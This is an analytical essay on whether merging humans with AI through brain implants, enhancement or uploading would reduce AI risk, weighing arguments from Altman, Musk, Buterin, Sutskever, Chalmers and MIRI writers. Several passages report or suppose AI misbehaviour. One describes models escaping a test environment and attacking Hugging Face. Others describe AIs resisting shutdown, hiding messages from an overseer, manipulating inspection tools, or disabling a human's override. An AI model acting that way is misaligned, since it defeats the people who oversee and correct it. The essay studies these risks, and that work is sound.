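# Whether Merging Humans with Machines Would Reduce or Increase the Risks from Advanced AI

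## What merging with machines means and how it could change AI risk

Merging means joining a human mind and an AI so closely that they act as one system. Several prominent technologists propose it as a way for people to survive the arrival of superintelligence, meaning an AI or other mind far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Others would rather raise human intelligence first, or copy human brains into computers, so that humanity is closer to matching a superintelligence when it meets one. Critics reply that none of these proposals determines what the AI will try to do, and that brain implants, altered genes and copied minds carry dangers of their own.

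Much of the vocabulary comes from transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to go far beyond the present limits of the human body and mind. In a standard introduction, the *Transhumanist FAQ*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) defines it both as a movement that wants to end ageing and greatly enhance human capacities and as the study of the promise and dangers of the technologies needed to do so. Even then, he counted the survival of the species among the things at stake. Transhumanism's usual opponents are called bioconservatives. *In defense of posthuman dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) places Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama among them and describes them as generally opposed to using technology to modify human nature. Much of that objection would still apply if merging with machines made AI perfectly safe.

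*Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity (healthspan, cognition or emotion) that greatly exceeds anything a current human can reach without new technology. Someone who stayed vigorous for three centuries but had an ordinary intellect would therefore qualify, though she would be no better placed than anyone else against a superintelligence. Bostrom's earlier FAQ also counted wholly synthetic AIs as posthuman. On that usage, a world that machines had taken over might count as a posthuman success, so discussions of merging need to use the word more narrowly, to mean a being descended from humans, or built out of them, whose capacities greatly exceed those of any present human. Bostrom's 2008 argument concerns only whether posthuman life could be good. He expressly sets aside feasibility, risk and social consequences,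 so the argument doesn't show whether becoming posthuman would be safe.

### Four things that people call a merge

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Merge* (2017) that the merge could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to close friendship with a chatbot. Because these forms differ so much, the claim that "the merge" lowers AI risk has no definite meaning until someone specifies the form.

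The mildest form of merging is everyday reliance on AI tools. Altman thinks this merge has already begun, because phones direct what people do, feeds shape their moods and search engines shape their opinions. These tools change people's habits, attention and beliefs through the ordinary senses. Developers keep improving the AI as people use it, a process Altman calls co-evolution. The AI's objective is still the one they gave it, which may not suit the user.

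Implants go further. A brain-computer interface (BCI) reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or does both. *The Merge*, by the journalist Ashlee Vance (not Altman's essay of the same title), describes how, in January 2024, a surgeon in Phoenix opened the skull of Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, and a robot sewed threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex. The implant, made by Neuralink, lets him move a cursor by thinking. Merge Labs, a company that Altman co-founded, claims it will connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes, according to *Sam Altman’s Merge Labs Receives Backing From OpenAI* (Bowden, 2026). A device that reads signals gives the person a new channel out of the brain, and one that writes them would also alter the brain activity on which thoughts and wishes depend. The AI at the other end gains a new input and adapts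 to one person's signals, but the connection does not by itself replace the AI's existing goals.

In the strict sense, merging means that a human and a machine become a single system, which goes far beyond controlling a cursor. The researcher Peter Turney proposed a merger of this kind, in which an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI at or above human level across a wide variety of domains) would be linked directly to a human brain until the two meld. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposed remedies, discuss this idea alongside an objection from Hugo de Garis that a computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that the hybrid would hardly differ from a pure AI. They answer that much depends on the design. An extension built on the brain's own architecture might leave a person's values roughly intact, while software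 very unlike a brain might change how the original brain works.

Biological enhancement changes how the brain develops or functions without connecting it to a machine. It is one form of human intelligence amplification, which means raising the intelligence of living or future people by any means. Methods include drugs, embryo selection and germline editing. In embryo selection, parents choose among embryos from in vitro fertilisation according to their genomes, typically using a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Germline editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, so that descendants can inherit the change. Biological enhancement affects AI only through what the enhanced people later decide to build, so calling it a merge is imprecise. It belongs in the debate because its advocates hope for the same result as advocates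 of merging.

Whole brain emulation, or uploading, means running a detailed copy of a particular brain on a computer so that the copy thinks as that brain did. In the procedure Bostrom describes, researchers would first scan the connections among some 100 billion neurons, perhaps slice by slice under an electron microscope. They would then need a model of how each type of neuron turns inputs into outputs and changes with learning, and a computer powerful enough to run the emulation. The person moves to a new medium, and the original brain may or may not survive the scan. Uploading does not require a separate AI, because the emulation is itself a digital mind. It starts out with human goals, but its operators could copy it, edit it or run it a thousand times faster than a brain. Those abilities also make value drift possible, which is a gradual change in what a mind or a society wants that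 it would not have endorsed beforehand.

### The risks from AI

These proposals should be judged against three kinds of danger, because a form of merging that reduces one danger may have no effect on another. At the extreme, each could be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future.

Most merge proposals address the danger of misaligned goals. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals that people intend, and it always matters which people. An AI can be misaligned even if its owner means well. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a hypothetical machine that is told to maximise the satisfaction of human preferences, and so rewires people's brains to want whatever is easiest to supply. Milder failures have already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment during an internal evaluation, reached the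 internet and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. An analyst interviewed in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) stressed that the models were still working on a task from humans, by a route the researchers had not anticipated, and that OpenAI could shut them down.

Misuse is a different risk because the AI may be perfectly aligned with its owner. AGI could give a small group overwhelming military, economic or political power, and the group could use AGI to design weapons or plan a takeover. Merging the group's members more closely with an obedient AI would not reduce this danger and might let them do more harm.

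People could also lose influence gradually, without any attack. Once a machine does a job about as well as a worker and for less money, employers have reason to switch. As more decisions pass to machines, institutions come to depend on them, and the machines become harder to replace even if they stop following instructions. Sotala and Yampolskiy quote the economic historian Gregory Clark, who observed that working horses could always have stayed employed at some wage, but that wage did not cover their feed. This scenario is a problem for the view that everyday reliance on AI is a protective merge, because growing reliance is how people would lose control.

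### Why ability does not bring good goals

People who doubt that greater intelligence would make a mind safe usually argue that it could understand what is right without wanting to do it. Sotala and Yampolskiy concede that a highly intelligent AI might well come to understand human values, but they note that people often understand one another's values and still disagree. They mention research on psychopaths in which therapy seemed to make some patients more dangerous, because better social skills made them better manipulators, though other psychologists are more hopeful about treatment. The same concern applies to people with enhanced brains, so some writers want any gain in intelligence to be accompanied by moral enhancement, the use of technology to improve people's motives.

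Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that an AI with strange goals could be dangerous whatever those goals are. An AI whose only aim is to prove theorems, for example, could prove more of them with more computers, money and energy, so it has a reason to acquire all three. It will also prove more theorems if it keeps running and keeps its present goal, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off or rewriting it. The same reasoning applies to an AI that aims to produce steel or play chess. Altman accepted a version of this argument before he wrote about merging. In 2015, in posts reproduced in *Sam Altman’s 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, he compared the likely attitude of such an AI with that of people washing bacteria off their hands. Blay Whitby, by contrast, argues that advanced AIs will have no particular motivation to act against people.

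The argument applies only to systems that plan well in pursuit of fairly open-ended goals, and it identifies a pressure on their behaviour that designers might be able to counteract. It matters to the merge debate because a human partner who can interrupt or redirect an AI is another possible obstacle to the AI's goal.

### Two accounts of risk

Any proposal to merge humans with machines or enhance them therefore needs separate assessments of how much it raises or lowers the likelihood of an AI catastrophe and what new risks it adds, such as hijacked implants or genetic harm. Arguments for merging tend to focus on the change in AI risk and arguments against it on the added risks, so both sides can misjudge the total risk even if they are right about the part they consider.

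A merge could lower the risk from AI and still raise the total risk of catastrophe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% without a merge and 8% with one, but that the merge adds an independent 3% chance of some other catastrophe, such as an attacker seizing control of millions of implants at once. The chance of avoiding both is then 0.92 × 0.97, or 0.8924, so the total risk is about 10.8%, slightly higher than the 10% without a merge. The merge would lower the total risk only if the added risk were below about 2.2%, which is 1 − (0.90/0.92).

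The total depends on the assumption that the two risks are independent. It would stay at 8% if implant disasters happened only in worlds where an AI catastrophe was going to happen anyway, and it would be 11% if the two never coincided. A single percentage also doesn't show how severe a catastrophe would be. Sotala and Yampolskiy count an event as catastrophic if it kills at least ten million people, which is far short of extinction. An infection after brain surgery is serious for the patient but doesn't belong in this total.

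Merging could also increase AI risk. Some work on merging may double as capabilities research, which makes AI systems more able rather than safer. Emulation research, for example, might help someone build AGI before the first emulation runs, though Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that the speed-up would be large. They also note that making only some AGIs safe is not enough. Even if merging made every AI with a human partner safe, AIs without one could still be dangerous, and an estimate of the 8% has to include them.

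### From Moravec to Merge Labs

Hans Moravec, a roboticist whose book *Mind Children* appeared in the late 1980s, proposed that people could keep up with AI by uploading themselves. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that he expected uploads to arrive after AGI and to remain weaker than it unless they became radically non-human. Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea and gave it a timetable. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted human-level AI around 2029 and an effective merger of humans and computers around 2045. He imagined people moving from brain-computer interfaces to tiny robots inside the brain and finally to full uploading, but he thought connecting brains to computers would keep people level with AI for only a couple of extra decades.

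Companies later took up the idea. Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016, and in his 2017 essay Altman reported that most guesses in Silicon Valley put the merge between 2025 and 2075. In June 2025 he wrote that "the merge happens slowly" (quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*). On 15 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it had joined the first funding round of Merge Labs, whose stated mission is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence (OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026)). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) reports that Bloomberg put the round at $252 million and a TechCrunch source put it at $250 million. Altman is a co-founder in a personal capacity, so the head of a leading AI developer is also helping to build the proposed link between people and AI.

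### The main positions

Altman and Musk want to join people to AI so that the two are on the same side. The policy writer Dean Ball, in *Humanity's Next Leap*, finds it hard to see how people will keep their collective grasp on the world without a faster fusion of man and machine. Advocates of intelligence amplification hope that smarter people could solve the problems of AI safety, but opponents reply that smarter people would also build dangerous AI sooner. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist, considers uploading more feasible and more reliable than any plan for making AGI safe. Sceptics of the merge answer that nobody could safely join a mind to an AI without first solving alignment, and others expect advanced AI to arrive before any enhancement strong enough to matter. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects to the goal itself, arguing that a successful merge would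 mean the disappearance of the human species.

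## The case for connecting human minds to AI

In the best-known argument for a merge, Altman reasoned in 2017 that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He expected superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces all to arrive unless people destroyed themselves first, and he thought that probably nobody could stop the process. Humans might then be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence", like the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed, and fade into a side branch of evolution. Alternatively, they could work out how to merge successfully. Altman wanted a single team whose members all care about one another's well-being, and he called a merge "probably our best-case scenario".

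That gives people a reason to want a merge, but no reason to expect the AI to cooperate. In *We're not in the Merge*, Hudson (2017) pointed out that Altman was assuming the machines would want to bring people with them. And an AI that already cared about everyone's well-being would hardly be a rival.

Elon Musk has a more concrete idea of how humans and AI could become one, which he explained to the blogger Tim Urban for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (April 2017). Musk pictures the mind in layers. The limbic system produces urges such as hunger and fear, and the cortex does most of the reasoning. A brain-computer interface would add a third, digital layer by connecting the brain to a personal AI in the cloud. People say that they are hungry even though the limbic system produces the urge. Musk expects that someone whose AI layer solved a problem would similarly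 feel that she had solved it herself, and that a disagreement with the AI would feel like being in two minds.

Musk thinks merging with AI will work only if the connection is fast enough. Typing with two thumbs is so slow by a computer's standards that the AI would act on its own, and he thinks an AI is more likely to turn on people the more separate it remains. Urban felt one night that he fully understood the idea of being the AI, but the next day he couldn't explain it to a friend. Musk's argument also needs more than a feeling of ownership. Urban warns in the same essay that a hacker with access to an implant might change how someone votes without her noticing, and the vote would still feel like her own.

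Musk's other reason is that spreading AI widely could prevent both a small group from monopolising it and an AI that nobody controls. He compares a monopoly to a world with only one Superman, who has Hitler's personality, and says there would be no problem if everyone came from Krypton. He therefore wants an AI extension to be available to everyone who wants one, so that billions of human-AI pairs decide about the future together. This could help against a would-be dictator, but only if enhanced people can defend themselves about as easily as other enhanced people can attack them, and Musk gives no evidence on that. When Urban asked whether an implant would be enough, given how much faster computers think, Musk conceded that it wouldn't solve every problem but called it "directionally correct".

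Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain Ethereum, argues for the merge by ruling out the alternatives. Fortune (2023) describes his 10,000-word essay "My techno-optimism" as a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen that shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but urges more caution about AI. Buterin first considers having a single trusted body build superintelligence, but doubts that people would trust any such body. In nine small polls he ran on Twitter, most respondents preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting one group monopolise it, and in seven of them by at least two to one. He then considers letting many companies build AIs that keep one another in check. Ethereum's developers attempted something similar with the software that runs their network, and the leading program's share fell from above 70% to under 45%, but only through deliberate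 effort. An AI that improves itself might pull ahead too quickly for such an effort to work. Buterin adds that even a stable balance among AIs could leave humans as their pets.

So Buterin would build tools that strengthen human thinking instead of replacing it. His first examples are modest, such as image editors in which an artist and an AI take turns improving a draft. Brain-computer interfaces would come next, shortening the exchange between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. Biological enhancement and perhaps uploading would follow. Because brain-computer interfaces read from and write to people's minds, he wants security-minded open-source developers to lead the work. He also thinks his approach has a practical advantage over campaigns to pause AI, which tell developers to stop without giving them anything else to build. Still, his respondents clearly liked delay, and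 he wonders whether a ban on the most advanced research might be more popular than licensing. He sets delay aside mainly because he thinks some small group will eventually build superintelligence unless there is a very powerful world government.

Dean Ball worries more about complexity than about conflict. In *Humanity's Next Leap*, he imagines everyone directing the AI equivalent of a company with a thousand expert employees, while these systems deal with one another in ways people can't follow in detail. He thinks people need augmentation to keep up, but this might require only headphones or other wearable devices that pick up brain signals, or even just a better user interface. He admits nobody knows whether any of this will let people keep pace. He also expects people who merge to outcompete those who don't, perhaps so easily that governments would have to protect anyone who opts out.

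Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, is the most reluctant of these advocates. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the first very powerful AIs must care about sentient life. Merging would come only afterwards, to keep the situation stable. Sutskever imagines each person having an AI that earns money for her, argues her case in politics and sends her a short report, after which she tells it to keep going. He considers this precarious because she no longer takes part in anything. Saying "I don't like this solution, but it is a solution", he proposed that people become "part-AI with some kind of Neuralink++", so that they understand whatever the AI understands. He therefore proposes merging to stop people from gradually losing influence, and leaves misaligned goals to other methods. He would also like some cap on the power of the strongest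 systems, though he isn't sure how to impose it.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives the argument its most systematic form. Once AI exceeds human intelligence, he sees four possibilities for people:

- Extinction.
- Isolation, in which people and AIs have little or no contact, perhaps because one side lives in a virtual world.
- Inferiority, in which they share a world and people are the lesser party.
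- Integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves.

Chalmers rejects isolation because it would cut people off from progress elsewhere. He thinks inferiority may be unworkable, since AIs will almost certainly run enormously faster than brains, and that it threatens to make human lives much less significant. Inferiority would be more attractive if the AIs valued human happiness above everything else, but he would still much rather be their peer. That leaves integration, and he adds that people who want to match the AIs' speed will probably have to give up their biological brains entirely in the long run. Kurzweil agrees, and also saw implants as a stage on the way to uploading. Chalmers is less persuaded by Kurzweil's dates, which depended on estimates of when researchers could emulate a whole brain, because he thinks most neuroscientists would find those estimates too optimistic.

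### The argument, premise by premise

None of these writers states the whole argument, but their reasons fit together as follows:

1. Someone will build superintelligent AI, and nobody can reliably prevent it. (Empirical.)
2. People who stay separate from that AI will lose control of their future, whether through conflict or because they stop taking part in decisions. (Empirical.)
3. Losing control would be very bad, even if the AI treated people kindly. (A value judgement.)
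4. A close enough link would make a person and an AI act together on what the person wants. (Empirical, once "what the person wants" has a clear meaning.)
5. Enough people could have such a link in time for it to matter. (Empirical.)
6. No other available plan offers better odds. (Empirical.)

Therefore, people should try to merge with AI.

The claim that nobody can prevent superintelligence is less secure than it sounds. Musk told Urban in 2015 that people shouldn't build such an AI, and by 2017 he had given up on stopping it. Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half, but he listed disasters, unwillingness and active prevention among the things that could interrupt the path to superintelligence. Buterin's reason for discounting prevention holds only if a small group with ordinary hardware could eventually build superintelligence. Altman ends his essay by calling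 for worldwide coordination on the merge, but a world capable of that could perhaps also agree to develop AI more slowly.

The prediction that humans who stay separate from AI would lose control is one of the stronger premises in the case for merging, because it doesn't require a hostile AI. In Sutskever's example, every AI obeys its owner, yet the owner still drops out of public life. The rivalry Altman describes does require a machine that seeks dominance, and Bostrom and Omohundro explain how an AI with strange goals could become one.

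Advocates disagree about how bad the loss would be. Musk compares the unmerged human of the future to a house cat, but says this would be a good outcome. Someone who agrees, and who thinks a benevolent superintelligence is achievable, has much less reason to accept surgery or a new kind of mind. Chalmers and Buterin care about meaningful agency as well as comfort, so for them even a human who was happy living like a pet would have lost something important. No experiment will settle this disagreement, although surveys could show how many people share each view.

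The argument is weakest where it claims that a link would make the human and the AI act together. Buterin supports merging partly because a superintelligence might think a thousand times faster than a person. At that ratio, the AI could do almost 17 minutes' worth of human thinking while a person made a one-second judgement. A faster interface would shorten the transmission but wouldn't speed up thinking in the brain. A wider speed gap therefore gives people more reason to fear being left behind, but also makes it harder to believe that a human connected to the AI would still be in control. Chalmers and Kurzweil end up at uploading partly because it would remove the limit of biological speed.

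Musk has always said that timing matters too. He told Urban that people shouldn't develop superintelligence too far before they can merge with it, and in 2017 he expected people without disabilities to be able to use interfaces in about eight to ten years. He had ruled out genetics as too slow, because a child takes twenty years to grow up.

Musk asked Urban why anyone would go in any direction other than connecting human minds to AI. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, by the pseudonymous writer niplav, suggests that the same effort may be better directed at interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. niplav, who claims no expertise in neuroscience or alignment, collected the arguments on both sides. Doing so raised niplav's estimate of the value of brain-interface research for alignment by a factor of perhaps 1.5, a number niplav admits to not having thought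 about much. niplav still ranked interpretability higher.

### How a link might carry human values into an AI

In Musk's favourite comparison, the cortex is much more intelligent than the limbic system, yet spends much of its time satisfying the limbic system's drives. Patel put a similar idea to Sutskever, that older parts of the brain supply a simple directive, such as to seek a successful mate, and the cortex works out what success means in modern society. If a simple system can steer a more intelligent one within the brain, perhaps a person could steer an AI in a similar way.

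Sutskever's reply to Patel shows that no one is close to copying how evolution gave people desires as abstract as wanting others to think well of them, which he finds mysterious. He had once speculated that the genome might mark a place in the brain and make people care about whatever happens there. But people who lose half their brain in childhood still develop all the usual regions in the other half, so he considers the theory false. niplav adds that the limbic system and the cortex are an imperfect comparison, because they don't have the relationship that worries people about AI, in which the more intelligent partner pursues different goals.

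niplav could find no clear account of what merging with an AI would involve, and so worked through the possibilities. In the most direct one, the human brain supplies the AI's reward signal, the score that the system tries to maximise. The AI describes a set of possible outcomes, an interface reads how desirable the person finds each of them, and the AI looks for the actions most likely to bring about the favourites. This could capture reactions that she would struggle to put into words. It also assumes that the brain contains something worth maximising. niplav doubts that brains store final values separately from habits and from things people want only as a means to something else. A reaction to a description can mislead as well. Someone might feel a rush of approval at a plan for cheap electricity and withdraw it on hearing which valley the dam would flood, so a great deal depends on what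 the AI chooses to describe. And an AI that maximises a reading from the brain would do just as well by changing the brain, as Sotala and Yampolskiy's preference-satisfying machine does.

A person could instead use the link to judge the AI's reasoning as it happens. Some researchers have proposed approval-directed systems, which choose the actions that an overseer would approve of. With a fast enough interface, the overseer might spot trouble in the reasoning, such as an attempt to hide messages in it, before the system acted. This would catch some plans whose results alone look harmless. But the benefit shrinks as AI improves. As niplav observes, if an interface makes the overseer twice as effective, an AI that becomes twice as capable cancels the gain. The AI's concepts may also grow so unfamiliar that the overseer has to judge a translation of them. An AI that understood both her psychology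 and her inspection tools could arrange its workings so that the tools displayed something designed to manipulate her.

Another design gives short-term tasks to the AI and long-term planning to a person with an implant, because misaligned goals would do the most harm in long-term planning. Buterin similarly argues that people who give feedback at every step have less incentive to hand high-level planning over to the AI, which makes plans that nobody wanted less likely. He cites the Open Agency Architecture, a proposal to split planning, execution and the interpretation of information into separate components, with feedback from different people between them. Of all the mechanisms, this one does the most to keep people in control of choosing goals, and developers could try versions of it today without brain implants. However, once AI plans better than people do, the human becomes the slowest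 part of the system, and a competitor who removes the human gets better results.

Finally, the human might be able to override the AI's actions, or the AI might draw its choices directly from activity in some part of her brain. To use an override, she only has to recognise a bad action in time and reject it, so this approach needs no theory of human values. But an AI that still pursued other goals would have a reason to disable the override or incapacitate her. niplav concludes that a merge helps only if the AI is already aligned or isn't a system that maximises a goal.

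These mechanisms need very different hardware. A reward signal needs only a device that reads the brain. Following an AI's reasoning in real time, at least as Sutskever envisions it, would require writing rich information into the brain, and so would any version of Musk's third layer. A person can already reject an action with a keyboard. niplav objects more broadly that most merge proposals only speed up what people can do by typing, which helps little unless some form of supervision already works.

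### Brain recordings as training data

The philosopher Robert Long made a smaller proposal in November 2021, which he called alignment aid. A device would record people's brain activity while they worked with an AI, and the recordings would be used to train the AI. The people wouldn't need to become part of the system, and the device wouldn't have to write to their brains. Long distinguished alignment aid from two other ways brain-computer interfaces might matter to AI safety: merging, and enhancement, which makes people more intelligent. He took this classification from an unpublished draft by Borg and Anders Sandberg.

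Long hoped that brain recordings would provide both more data and better data. Someone who spends half an hour answering questions at a computer produces a few pages of text. A recording of her brain over the same half hour contains far more data, although much of it is noise. The recording might also show something about how she reached her answers. Developers worry that an AI trained only on human answers will learn to produce the right sentences by inhuman reasoning, which could fail in unfamiliar situations. Training it on brain activity as well might push it towards human ways of thinking.

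Most of Long's suggestions for using the data came from conversations with the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, and they build on existing training methods. One method is imitative amplification, in which a person answers hard questions with the help of copies of a model, and developers train the next model to imitate the result. They could also train it to predict some of the person's brain recordings. In another method, debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner. Recording the judge's brain might provide more information than a yes or no, such as approval mixed with unease. One reader of the proposal suggested scoring a dozen or more reactions at once, including disgust, amusement and excitement, because nobody can introspect on that many together. He or she also cautioned that several of the relevant brain regions lie deep inside the head,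 and that skin conductance or facial expressions might work better.

Brain data might also help with value learning, in which an AI infers what people want from what they say and do. Behaviour usually fits more than one explanation. A man who gives to charity every December may care about the recipients or about looking generous, and his bank records don't show which. Long hoped that neural data would rule out some explanations, even if nobody ever located values in the brain.

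Researchers would first have to do a lot of groundwork, because a model can't interpret a pattern of brain activity until someone has matched it to a known state. They could do this by showing people disgusting or funny things, asking what they felt and recording the result. Hubinger wanted to know how much meaningful information a recording would hold, after removing noise, compared with what the same person could type in 30 minutes. Long couldn't say how much of the brain a device would have to cover, or in how much detail. He thought existing devices worn outside the skull might be enough, including EEG, which picks up electrical activity at the scalp, and fNIRS, which uses near-infrared light. Neither can record single neurons, which still requires implants.

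Work on decoding brain activity gives some reason for optimism. Ball reports that researchers at Meta used magnetic recordings of the brain to guess accurately which objects people had in mind, and that other teams used fMRI scans to decode language people had thought but not spoken. He suggests that an AI with enough of this data might express a person's wishes better than she can. But recognising that someone is thinking of a horse is much simpler than recognising whether she would still endorse a plan after a week's reflection.

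Long reported no experiments. The safety researchers he spoke to didn't know of anyone using even the cheaper signals, such as heart rate or pupil size, partly because text still offered so much to explore at lower cost. He thought small trials with EEG or fNIRS would teach researchers a lot. One obvious trial would compare a brain signal with asking people to rate each answer from 1 to 10, since Long wasn't sure the signal would do significantly better. Sutskever's 2025 suggestion isn't relevant here, because he wants understanding to pass from the AI to the person, while Long's data would pass from the person to the AI.

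Better data could also make some AI designs less safe, as another reader of Long's proposal pointed out. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an AI tries to help a person while learning what she wants. It accepts her corrections because it is uncertain about what she wants and they give it information. Once it can predict her accurately, her corrections give it no new information, so it loses its reason to defer to her, even if it is wrong about what she wants. Developers who want to train on brain data would therefore need a method of learning values that gets safer as the data improves.

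## Whether making people more intelligent first would make AI safer or only sooner

Musk ruled out genetic enhancement because a child takes twenty years to grow up. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would delay AI to allow that time. They explain their plan in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The world would first shut down frontier AI development. Biologists would then look for ways to raise human intelligence, and the enhanced people would spend years or decades working out how to align a superintelligence with the interests of humanity as a whole.

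Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is solvable, but not by people at today's level of intelligence, because researchers can't reliably tell whether a solution they believe in would work. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who kept thinking they could turn lead into gold. Humanity survived the alchemists' mistakes, but a mistake with superintelligence could kill everyone. Some scientists need far less correction from experiment than others. Einstein, for example, worked out general relativity from very little evidence. People a step or two more intelligent than Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't.

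Many AI researchers would like to hand the alignment problem to AI. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve it would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. Enhanced humans would still have ordinary human emotions and much the same brain, so they would start out caring about other people. As some readers point out, both plans leave alignment to a smarter mind that doesn't exist yet, but AI developers must find out what goals a capable system has, while enhancement would begin with people whose motives others can judge fairly well. This advantage shrinks as the enhancement grows, since nobody knows whether someone far outside the present human range would keep ordinary motives. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want modest, gradual gains in people who are visibly altruistic and who work in a well-designed institution. They accept that it is reasonable to fear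 a power grab by such a team.

The plan doesn't work without the shutdown, because Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect enhanced researchers to win a six-year race against the rest of the AI industry. Even the longer delays now under discussion may be too short. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, wants to delay superintelligence to 2040, when a child born in 2027 would turn thirteen.

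Tsvi Benson-Tilsen spent about a decade on alignment research, much of it at MIRI, and now works on human intelligence amplification (HIA). He also puts a pause first, but writes in *New cause area* (2026) that "in the long run, you still need an out". In November 2025 he wrote two essays on whether amplification would provide one. *HIA and X-risk part 1* gives his reasons for thinking it would lower existential risk from AGI, and *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists every reason he could think of that it might raise the risk. He doesn't believe everything in part 2, but some of it worries him. He has in mind gains of 30 or 50 IQ points, and he assumes the method would be open to everyone because restricting access would be unfair and impractical. Yudkowsky and Soares picture a carefully chosen team, which could be selected for good judgement as well as intelligence. That would avoid some of the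 objections below, all of which apply to Benson-Tilsen's open-access version.

### The reversal test

Benson-Tilsen's shortest argument borrows a test that Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord published in *The Reversal Test* (2006). They suspected that many objections to cognitive enhancement came from status quo bias, a preference for things as they are simply because they are that way. In the test, someone who thinks that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall is asked whether lowering it would be good. If she says that lowering it would also be bad, she is claiming that the present level happens to be about the best one, and she needs to explain that coincidence. She may be able to, since evolution might have settled on the present level because more intelligence has hidden drawbacks, or the change itself might be too disruptive.

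Bostrom and Ord devised a second version for people who offer reasons of this kind. In it, a poison that slightly damages everyone's brain gets into the water supply, and a safe gene therapy would raise intelligence just enough to make up for the damage. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than before. Few people would then want to undo the therapy, and anyone who would keep it has little reason to refuse it in a world without the poison.

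Benson-Tilsen applies the first version to existential risk. He says that making people less intelligent wouldn't lower the risk and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the safest, so raising it would probably lower the risk. He adds that this isn't really a proof.

The argument is weaker when applied to AI risk alone than when applied to overall consequences. Hardly anyone wants humanity to be less intelligent, because that would mean worse medicine and more poverty. But a less intelligent humanity would also take longer to build AGI, and might never manage it. Someone who thinks that human ingenuity creates the danger can therefore say, without any bias towards the status quo, that lower intelligence would be safer in this one respect.

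Benson-Tilsen's second essay contains another reason of the kind that Bostrom and Ord's test calls for. Laws, professional norms and ways of persuading people have adapted to humans as they are now, so a fast change could disrupt whatever ability society has to control dangerous technology. For example, countries might fight over who may use enhancement and have no attention left for AI. This argument applies mainly to sudden changes, because enhancement that took several generations would give institutions time to adjust.

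### Which research would speed up

Benson-Tilsen's more substantial argument is that good outcomes take more ideas than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do afterwards. Similarly, he thinks it is much easier to make an AI that wreaks havoc than one that benefits people. Someone who just wants to build a powerful AI can also keep trying until something works, while people who want the first AGI to be safe may get only one attempt. They have to understand the problem in advance, so extra intelligence should help them more than it helps others.

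But basic AI research is also short of ideas. In his second essay, Benson-Tilsen distinguishes exploratory research into how minds could work from the large training runs that companies use to scale up proven methods. Training runs depend heavily on money and computing power, while exploratory research depends on difficult ideas, so he guesses that amplification would speed up exploratory research more than most other work. Exploratory research also appeals to people who like ambitious technical puzzles and want to work alone. Training runs would gain indirectly, because the companies behind them can offer enhanced people money and status. Those companies might also hurry if they feared that enhanced people would replace them or shut them down.

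A shutdown would be harder to enforce on exploratory research, which enhancement would speed up most, than on training runs. Regulators can detect a large data centre by its energy use, heat and chips, but they would struggle to detect someone with an ordinary computer and an original theory. A plan that begins with a shutdown therefore needs either a way to restrain exploratory research as well or enough progress on alignment to stay ahead of it.

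Greater intelligence would help regulation less. Campaigners already know how to explain the danger of AGI, and they mostly lack time and labour. Politicians need time to understand the problem and negotiate, and most people already alive would receive little or no enhancement. Benson-Tilsen worries that beyond some threshold regulators could no longer keep up, as has happened to some extent with tax evasion and pirated media.

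Enhancement could make AI more dangerous if it sped up technical research more than diplomacy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without enhancement AGI is 20 years away, an effective treaty takes 15 years and solving alignment takes 60. The treaty would arrive before AGI. If enhancement doubled the speed of all technical research but hardly affected diplomacy, AGI would arrive after 10 years, five years before the treaty, and alignment would still take 30. Doubling the speed of both kinds of research doesn't change which finishes first. For alignment to be solved before AGI arrives, without a treaty, enhancement would have to speed up alignment research more than three times as much as AGI research.

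Benson-Tilsen gives several reasons to expect the reverse. Capabilities researchers can run many experiments at once, see quickly what works and combine their results. Alignment researchers often make progress by learning why an approach can't succeed. He compares this with P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science, where mathematicians have shown that whole families of proof strategies will fail. Anyone who doesn't know those results is likely to waste time on one of these strategies, so adding people leads to a lot of duplicated effort. Alignment also depends more than capabilities research does on patience, humility and a habit of looking for flaws in one's own ideas, which IQ tests don't measure well.

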